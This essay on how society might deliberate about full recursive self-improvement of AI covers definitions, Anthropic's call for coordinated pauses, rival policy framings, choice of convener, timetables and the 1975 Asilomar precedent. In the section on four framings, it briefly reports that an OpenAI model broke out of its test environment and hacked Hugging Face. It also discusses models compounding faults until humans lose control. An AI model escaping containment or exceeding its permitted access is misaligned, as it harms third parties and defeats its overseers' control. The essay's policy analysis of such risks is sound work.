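# Multi-stakeholder deliberation on full recursive self-improvement: who takes part and how coordination options are built

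## What full recursive self-improvement means and why wider discussion is being asked for

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In its full form, AI systems would design, train and refine their own successors without needing humans to direct the work. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help to design more capable ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that Good's argument concerned a feedback process in technology. A single program rewriting its own code is only one form of that process. For decades, the subject was left to theorists. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by late 2026 it was considered a real possibility, and a start-up called Recursive had based its whole business on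 it.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already hand much of the work to AI. Anthropic reports that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*). METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training.

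In June 2026 Anthropic asked for outside help in deciding what to do if that last limit no longer holds. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. They say the world lacks both a deliberative process for the question and a credible way for developers to slow down together.

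### Who directs the work

Full recursive self-improvement differs from AI assistance in who decides what to do next. With AI assistance, a researcher decides what to build and asks a model for part of it, such as code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in September 2026 that developers had worked this way for years, using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

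In substantially automated research, AI agents write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, while people choose the problems and judge the output. In an Anthropic project of April 2026, for example, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

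Full recursive self-improvement would remove that human part too, though people might still own the buildings and pay for the electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that even a highly autonomous process need not be independent of human infrastructure, so anyone who claims to have seen one has to say how much humans still do, and where. A rising share of AI participation is not enough to show that self-improvement is full, because if AI did 90% of the work and people kept the 10% that consists of choosing directions, people would still be directing it.

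They might also be directing it in name only. Under the definition behind Anthropic's 26%, a human supervises, course-corrects and approves outputs, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* observes that none of this requires the human to understand the work. A company could keep a person at every approval step while its models made the real decisions. The test has to be who actually directs the work, which is much harder to check than whether a person approved it.

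### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, the exponential trend stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data cannot produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's systems would still spread through the economy and change it, but governments and societies would have more time to adapt than in the other two futures. Anthropic includes this future for completeness but thinks it unlikely, since no capability it measures has yet levelled off.

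In another future, developers keep making compounding efficiency gains. AI does most of the development work, humans still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people does what once took 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company thinks the evidence points to this future, which it worries could bring surveillance of whole populations and manipulation tailored to individuals.

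The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress would then depend on computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms, and people would shift mostly to oversight and verification. The models might be aligned well enough with human intentions to solve safety problems that people have not been able to, or to stop if they could not. Alternatively, small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until humans lost control. Favaro and Clark concede that nobody may have the tools to tell which of these is happening.

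Most of the evidence concerns compounding gains under human direction, while the call for deliberation is mainly about what might come after. Whether those gains lead to that next stage depends largely on "research taste", the ability to choose problems and recognise dead ends. Anthropic's own test of this gave mixed results. Claude proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases chosen because the researcher had gone astray, but in only about 20% of cases where the researcher had chosen well. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the growing share of AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made a great leap. People who expect the first future will take part in any serious discussion of the third, and a process that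 takes the third for granted will lose them at the start.

### One phrase, several meanings

Companies disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" covers. Mint reports that some apply it to any case in which AI feeds into model improvement, and others only to AI that pursues that goal with full autonomy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, takes the broad view. It counts AI that curates or creates training data for its successors as a form of recursive improvement, one that is plausibly happening already, and treats full automation of research as the case with the largest effects. The technical literature uses the term even more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers by what gets improved and how far the loop runs without people, to separate a model that refines its own answers from open-ended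 recursion.

The meaning of recursive self-improvement has shifted even within Anthropic. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote for the company, "We are not there yet", referring to AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation, with people still in charge, so both statements can be true.

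Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, distinguished two kinds of recursion more clearly in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and develop its successor autonomously, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. Humans don't do this either, since each generation adds to what the next one can learn, but parents do not design better brains for their children. METR's finding concerned progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that researchers mostly do the specifying, within objectives that managers set. He therefore considers the study good evidence of weak recursion and almost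 no evidence of strong recursion.

Ball wants laws and norms worldwide to keep humans in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI as an input to better AI. The distinction lets someone fear the loss of human control without condemning all use of AI to improve AI. It is less useful for marking where danger starts, because Ball expects that even weak recursion could speed up progress beyond anything seen so far and raise the risks in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. There is also no clear line between the two kinds of recursion in practice, since "make this training code faster" is a task that a human specifies, and so, in a sense, is "build a better model".

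Suppose a forum votes on the sentence "No company should pursue recursive self-improvement without public consent." A participant who uses the broad meaning would read this as a ban on something every frontier developer has done for years. A participant who uses the narrow meaning would read it as a ban on something nobody yet does, which a company could sign without changing what it does now. The two may vote the same way for unrelated reasons, or disagree while wanting the same rule. A government would learn almost nothing from the tally, and nobody could use it to write a measurable trigger (the condition that brings an agreed action into force).

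Participants need to agree on which outcome a proposal aims to prevent, but they also need to know which activity it would limit. In late November, Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he carefully distinguished from the use of AI as an aid, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Yet his rule would work by restricting the use of AI as an aid. For a period initially set at 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Slowing the earlier steps may be the only way to prevent the last one, but someone who had agreed only that AI should not build AI without people would be surprised by this restriction.

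Thresholds can be similarly misleading. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated" progress, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be able to plausibly attribute the change to AI automating that research. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both conditions concern the speed of progress and its cause, so a company could meet them while humans still direct every project.

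### What Anthropic asked for

In the June essay, Favaro and Clark want frontier developers to be able to slow down or pause temporarily if needed, so that social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) can keep up. They do not call for an immediate pause. For a pause to be a meaningful option, several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

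The second part of the request is verification. Each developer would need to establish that the others had really stopped. Favaro and Clark think even detection, a lower standard, is much harder here than in other kinds of arms control, because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification regimes are possible, but add that these took decades to build. If a working system existed, Anthropic "expects", but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause when other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

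Anthropic said that in the coming months it would organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies about full recursive self-improvement and better options for coordination, and would publish the results. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company also planned to engage lawmakers.

Anthropic argues that one developer could pause at once, but that this would achieve much less because it would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberative process that is missing. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a lone pause would not oblige anyone else to stop, bring rivals or governments into talks, or settle the terms of a joint pause. It is less convincing as a reason to carry on, because a company could both pause and convene talks. Amodei's own account of how Anthropic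 influences its industry, which he describes as a "race to the top", also relies on unilateral steps that others then copy. In September the company committed alone to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access close to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. However, a developer gives up far less of its lead by admitting an evaluator than by pausing, so the precedent applies only in part.

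Some outsiders doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine, including Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. The magazine also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering only days earlier. The company's later record is mixed. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to build the option of a pause. Yet he also argues for slowing down, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, without waiting for its competitors. People whom Anthropic now invites to discuss coordination can fairly ask whether a pause is still an option or only a slowdown.

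### What makes the subject hard to deliberate

Work toward recursive self-improvement happens inside companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the acceleration that METR measured are internal ones that Anthropic has not released, so almost nobody in the public debate has used the systems being discussed. The law does not help much, because many rules apply only when a company deploys a model to the public and so do not cover a model used only for research inside the company that trained it.

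Developers also hold most of the evidence. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, its body for studying AI's effects on society, it said that the institute has information that only the builders of frontier systems possess. METR saw some of this evidence, but it states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement for the 80% estimate much more than METR would like. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers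 how to go faster. The second reason is a real difficulty, because publishing the facts that would best inform a discussion of the danger might also increase that danger.

AI may also advance faster than institutions can respond. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI may go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. According to Favaro and Clark, the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If that rate held, there would be three doublings during a year-long deliberation, and its recommendations would apply to systems able to handle tasks eight times as long as those its members had studied. Automated research could shorten the doubling time further. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers,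 in which the estimated increase in the pace of progress ranges from two-fold to 20-fold. That range is too wide to be a good basis for a timetable, but even a two-fold increase would be hard for a legislature to keep up with.

Each developer fears that if it pauses, a rival that continues could take its lead. This fear affects the discussions as well as any later agreement, because it gives a company reasons to say little about its methods, describe its rivals as reckless and favour rules that it already meets. States have the same worry. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Not every developer wants to slow down. According to Mint, Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027.

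### Dialogue, deliberation and negotiation

Statements about "involving society" conflate processes that differ in who takes part and what they produce. In a stakeholder dialogue, representatives of organised interests hold structured talks. They take part because they have relevant knowledge, represent a group or could block a decision. These talks can produce a common vocabulary, a clear account of where the parties actually disagree, and draft options that specialists have tested for weaknesses. The talks cannot show what the wider public would accept.

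Public deliberation brings in people who represent no organisation. Organisers often choose them by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Participants learn about an issue from balanced evidence, discuss it and reach considered judgements. They produce recommendations with reasons, or organisers measure how their opinions change as they learn more. The group has no power over a company or a ministry unless someone with power has promised to respond to it.

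Negotiation takes place between parties who can commit themselves. They bargain, trade concessions and withhold information, and if they succeed, they agree on a contract, a code or a treaty. Their agreement does not make the terms fair to people who took no part in the negotiation.

The invitees Anthropic listed in June fit a stakeholder dialogue, but the coordinated pause it wants to make possible would require negotiation, partly between states. Amodei writes of "necessary public deliberations" in his September essay, and OpenAI has said that whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". A meeting of experts and lobbyists provides neither public deliberation nor democratic choice. Confusing these processes causes practical problems. Companies that suspect a dialogue is really a negotiation send lawyers and disclose nothing, and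 citizens who believe they are deciding when they are only advising feel cheated afterwards.

Amodei's waiting period shows how different groups might divide the work. Engineers, evaluators and civil society groups in a dialogue could ask how to measure "much more capable", and whether the exemption for safety work is a loophole, since, as Ball observes, interpretability and alignment research can also improve capabilities. A citizens' assembly could judge how much delay to new medicines people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and whether a company, a regulator or a legislature should have the power to extend the wait, but it would be badly placed to choose between 60 and 90 days. People who can sign on behalf of a company or a state would need to decide which developers the rule binds, what inspectors may see and what happens if a developer in another country does not wait.

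## Setting the question, the convener and the timetable

Whoever writes the question for a deliberation settles part of the answer. Asking "How should developers pace automated AI research?" assumes that the research continues, while asking "What would have to be true before anyone builds AI that builds itself?" assumes that it stops. Anthropic said in June that people outside AI companies should be involved (Olson and Schechner, Wall Street Journal), but involvement can mean anything from choosing the question to commenting on a finished draft.

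### Four framings

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The proposal places the burden of proof on developers, because the ban would remain in place without agreement. It also creates a role for a deliberative process in establishing whether scientists agree and the public consents, but the statement doesn't specify who would do this.

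Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. A successful deliberation could lift the ban in the 2025 statement, but lifting the bill's permanent ban would require a new law.

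In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of frontier developers ask for much less. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that the letter appeared days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

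The letter shows how wording can win support. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that the letter separates preparing from acting, says "pacing" where earlier appeals said "pause", and never spells out the worst outcomes. People could therefore sign it while disagreeing about how bad the danger is, and it drew 1,224 signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose objections Mowshowitz reprints, dislikes the letter for much the same reason. He argues that opening a sentence with "To realize AI's potential" assumes AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. I think both are right about what the wording does, and a convener who copies it will get equally broad and vague agreement.

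It is also easy to read too much into the signatures. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Senior researchers signed at higher rates, and Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, but the other 96% of staff at those companies may disagree, be indifferent or never have seen it.

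Amodei signed the letter, and his September essay goes further. He wants developers to improve capabilities more slowly now, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the relevant faults, so nobody could have used the time well. Current models do show them, he argues, and an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes evaluators inside each company, then coordination among developers in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian states, though not strictly in that order.

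People who favour prohibition think this gets the default wrong. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as offering to slow to 50, but revised the figure to 85 when Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the edge could be anywhere, the only safe choice is to stop. Amodei would presumably answer that the danger is easier to see than this and that tests can show where it begins. Whether tests can do so is a factual question that participants could examine before they debate how fast development should go.

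Dean Ball thinks developers should continue as long as humans keep practical control. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), he opposed setting safety standards for automated research at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones and thought bad ones might make safety worse. He wanted independent auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, noting that a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts would do little for investors if nobody audited them. Ball also signed the July letter because he considers it negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he does not know whether one will be necessary. A convener who sorts participants into camps by their signatures will therefore sort some of them wrongly, since one person can hold two of these framings.

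The remaining framing rejects a slowdown, and its American and Chinese proponents have nearly opposite reasons. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping himself called it a "Cold War playbook", but that attribution deserves some caution.

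Trump fears that a slowdown would end the United States' lead, while the Global Times fears that it would make that lead permanent. The first fear fits a slowdown by American companies alone, which would narrow the gap. The second fits a slowdown by everyone while the United States kept restricting chip exports, in which case the gap would probably last. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei pairs his proposed slowdown with such restrictions. If a forum asks how democracies can slow down without losing their lead, then, no Chinese official could accept the question.

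Before publishing a question, a convener can show the draft to someone from each camp and ask whether they could give the answer they favour. One wording that might pass is "Under what conditions, if any, should AI systems direct the development of their successors, and who should decide whether those conditions hold?" A supporter of prohibition can answer "none", or "once scientists and the public agree". Ball can answer "while people keep practical control", and an opponent of any slowdown can answer "whatever conditions the developer chooses". The wording still leans slightly toward caution, because asking about conditions suggests that there should be some. No wording is perfectly neutral, so it helps to publish the rejected drafts and explain why they were rejected.

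### Breaking the question into parts

Even when it is fairly worded, a question this large mixes facts, values and law, and no single group can handle all three well. The factual part covers how much of AI research AI systems now direct, how quickly that is changing and what could go wrong. Specialists should handle this part, including some who expect progress to stall. They don't need to agree, because a list of their disagreements, with the evidence that would settle each one, is more useful to later participants than a compromise estimate that none of them believes.

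Technical skill gives experts no special authority to decide how much risk to accept. Soares describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%. Specialists can explain why the estimates differ, but they are no more entitled than a nurse or a bus driver to decide whether a 2% chance of destruction is worth accepting for earlier cures. That decision suits a citizens' assembly, with a legislature to give its judgement legal force.

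Triggers turn that judgement into something people can measure. Writing them is work for engineers and evaluators, along with a few people whose job is to find loopholes in the draft. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to caps on computing power. He would block a model that crossed a threshold without matching gains in safety. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave those to a qualified agency, so the hardest part of the trigger still has to be written.

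Conditions for resuming get less attention than triggers, though whether many people accept a pause depends on them. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised at the same time to fight against a permanent pause. Specialists can say whether developers have fixed the fault that caused a pause, but the public must again judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The 2025 statement similarly separates scientific consensus from public buy-in.

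Someone must also decide whether a trigger or a condition has been met. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks who audits Amodei's risk reports and who decides whether they are good enough. Citizens can say what sort of body they would trust to decide this, but only governments and companies can agree to obey it. They should settle this early, before anyone knows which company the first ruling will hurt.

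### Who should convene

A convener needs access to evidence, independence from the parties, enough speed to report in time, and some power to get the result carried out. No likely candidate has all four. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has run this process under each kind of convener.

| Convener | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
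| Frontier developer | Full for its own systems, poor for its rivals' | Low | Weeks | Over itself only |
| National government | Can demand it by law | Mixed, as it has a stake in rivalry between states | Weeks for an executive, years for a legislature | High at home, limited abroad |
| National academy | By invitation | High, though its experts may know the people they assess | Months | None |
| United Nations | Whatever states and companies offer | High toward any one company or state | Often years | Little without the major powers |
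| Independent non-profit | By invitation | Free of commercial stakes, but may hold a position | Weeks to months | None |

Governments have already used powers over AI companies that no academy has. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But the US government is hardly a neutral host. Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic was suing the government for designating it a supply-chain risk. By June, Inc. Russia (2026) was relaying a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, helping it use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. Chinese participants would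 have reason to distrust a forum run by either the US government or Anthropic.

The United Nations could host both countries, but it moves slowly. Member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, then took another eleven months to pass the resolution establishing them. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would have grown almost sevenfold over those eleven months.

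Non-profits can move quickly and have no shares to protect, but they are not necessarily impartial. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared the day before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The institute could be a valuable participant, but Anthropic's staff would expect a forum it convened to find against them. A non-profit that specialises in running deliberations and takes no position on AI would be a better choice.

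It makes sense to divide the convener's job among several bodies. A government could commission the process, demand the evidence and promise a public response by a fixed date. An academy could run the expert panel, and a specialist non-profit could run the citizens' assembly. A small steering group with a member from each of the four camps would approve the question. No participant would then control both the question and the evidence, though the division would slow the process somewhat, and each body may blame the others if the process fails.

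### When a developer convenes

Anthropic's plan to convene talks itself is a useful test of how much a conflict of interest matters. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and that the company has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A long pause could cut the revenue that pays for those commitments. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could advance faster than oversight, the same danger it would ask a forum to weigh.

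Anthropic might steer the talks away from a pause, but it could also gain from some kinds of restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and a rule that slowed everyone equally could protect the leader. When Amodei announced the 14-day wait and called for a legal speed limit, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not see the news as a serious threat to profits. Anthropic's bias could favour either weak rules or rules that protect incumbents, so outsiders cannot correct for it simply by assuming that the company is too lenient.

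Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than its share price does. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which attempted none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company's leaked draft bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei now says that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. If Anthropic backs a bill on those terms, the critics' case will be much weaker, and Bullock has said that he would change his mind.

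Anthropic's main reply to the charge of a conflict of interest is that only builders of frontier systems have the necessary information. This is largely true at present, and an outside convener who did not know what the unreleased models could do might spend months on the wrong question. But a company can give evidence without being the convener, and courts do not let the main witness choose the jury. A government could require the company to testify, or the company could agree to it in advance. A better argument for letting Anthropic start the process is that nobody else may do so in time.

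If Anthropic starts the deliberation, it should hand over control immediately. It could pay a fixed sum that it cannot withdraw, promise to answer an independent secretariat's questions, and let that secretariat choose the participants and publish the report without company approval. Anthropic's representatives would declare their shareholdings when they speak. These steps would stop the company from choosing the question, the participants and the published conclusions, but a conflict of interest would remain because the company could still be slow or selective in providing evidence.

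### How long the process can take

At the four-month doubling time that Favaro and Clark give, the length of task that AI systems can handle grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) over t months. It would grow about 1.4 times during a two-month process, about 2.8 times during a six-month one and 8 times during a year-long one. A year-long assembly that began when systems could handle tasks of two working days would therefore report when they could handle tasks of sixteen, or more than three working weeks. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, task length would grow 64 times over the year.

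The calculation extends a trend that could speed up or slow down, and task length is only a partial guide to danger. Still, it shows that findings about what current models can do will go out of date fastest, perhaps in four months. People's views about how much risk to accept for faster medical progress should last longer, although a frightening incident could change them suddenly. Deliberation about values can therefore move more slowly than the assessment of facts, which needs to be quick and repeated.

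A staged timetable could start with a panel of about fifteen specialists, who would have eight weeks to agree on definitions, list the disputed facts and draft a provisional trigger. Recruitment for a citizens' assembly would begin the same day. Its members would receive the panel's report at their first session and deliberate for about six months. In the ninth month they would report on acceptable risk, conditions for resuming and the kind of adjudicator they would trust. By then the length of tasks AI systems can complete would have grown almost fivefold since the start.

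A small standing body would take over the panel's staff in the third month and publish an updated account of the facts every four months. It would also keep a list of the assumptions behind the assembly's advice. If an assumption failed, for instance because models began choosing research directions better than people, the body would recall the assembly's members for a weekend. Its staff should not rewrite the advice, since they were never asked to judge how much risk is acceptable.

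Developers would need to promise an interim measure at the start, in case the danger arrives in month five. The waiting period that Amodei proposes for legislation is an obvious candidate. It would last 60 to 90 days, which is long enough for the panel's work but not for the assembly's unless an agency extended it. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period would be too short for either.

The main weakness of this timetable is that the fast panel writes the definitions that everyone else uses. If the panel presents the question as how fast to proceed, a ban may never come up. The assembly should therefore be free to call its own witnesses and reopen the question, even if that uses up one of its sessions.

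### Asilomar, 1975

The best-known precedent began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and some of them feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a committee on the subject. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments voluntarily until an international meeting had discussed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

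About 140 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety and deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This narrow agenda helped the participants finish in less than four days, but it also meant that they hardly discussed whether the wider public wanted the research.

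They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that rose with the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The process took 23 months from letter to rules. The moratorium mattered because it let Berg's colleagues take that long while the experiments they feared most were on hold. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow more than fiftyfold in the same time.

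The public got involved anyway in the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard University planned. The council imposed its own moratorium and appointed a review board of local residents. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. One board in a university city is weak evidence, but its members handled a technical subject and reached a conclusion close to the scientists'. Consulting residents earlier might have spared the scientists a second dispute.

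At the time of the Asilomar conference, publicly funded scientists dominated recombinant DNA research, and the agency that funded them could enforce the result, although its guidelines did not bind private companies. Even then, Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique three months before the conference. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists should hold such discussions early, because it is too late once company scientists dominate a field. Companies already dominate frontier AI, so a convener today could not obtain a moratorium by persuading researchers, as Berg's committee did, and would need either the companies' consent or a government's order.

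## Choosing who takes part

There are three good reasons to give someone a seat in a deliberation on recursive self-improvement: the outcome will affect them, they know something the others need, or they could carry out the result or block it. Each reason would bring in different people. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who fears that driverless trucks will take his job and sees nothing he can do about it. He deserves a seat because the outcome will affect him, but he has no inside knowledge and no power to block anything. The head of a chip company could block a slowdown without understanding AI research or having more to fear from it than Theusch does.

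The three reasons for including someone (being affected, having knowledge and having the power to block an agreement) conflict most over the developers. Their staff know the most and their managers can refuse to comply, so two of the reasons favour giving them many seats. But if the power to block brought extra votes, companies would have a veto inside the forum as well as the one they already have outside it. It makes more sense for each reason to justify a different kind of participation. People who are affected should get votes. People with knowledge should get time to give evidence, and some votes so that the other members cannot simply ignore them. Those with the power to block should be heard early, so that the forum does not discover in its last week that no chip maker will cooperate.

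### Companies, their staff and their suppliers

American frontier developers know their own unreleased models and would have to carry out any slowdown, which could cost them revenue. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance risk staying in second place. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, argues that they trail mainly because American companies can get more computing power, and that a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing. Goldstein also notes that Anthropic's June essay never uses the word "China", even though its plan needs developers in several countries to stop together.

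Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, need their own seats. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter of 24 July that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A frontier developer therefore cannot speak for open-weight developers. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an agreement that relies on withdrawing dangerous models would be hard to apply to open-weight developers, and they could lose their way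 of working.

Employees of AI companies see unreleased systems and can refuse to work on them. Representatives chosen by their colleagues may say things that managers would not, but letting management choose them just gives the company an extra seat. Many employees also own shares, so a pause they ask for could cost them money, and some could lose their jobs to the automation they are building.

Chip and cloud suppliers know where the computing power is. Goldstein thinks a pause cannot be enforced unless someone monitors the supply chain, including by physically checking the hardware. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing. A pause would reduce these companies' sales, and they have little to gain from one except a possible market for chips that can report how they are being used.

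### Governments with and without frontier developers

Ministries can negotiate with other states and write regulations, while legislators can give an agreement legal force and withdraw it after an election. Security agencies may know more than anyone else about secret foreign projects, but they are also customers of AI companies. The US National Security Agency, which reportedly uses Anthropic's models in offensive cyber operations, could lose an offensive tool if development slowed. A forum should treat it as an interested party, even when it advises on safety.

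AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, have technical staff whose pay does not depend on a developer's sales. But the institutes would probably gain money and authority from any agreement that requires model testing, and they depend on developers for access to models and on ministers for their budgets.

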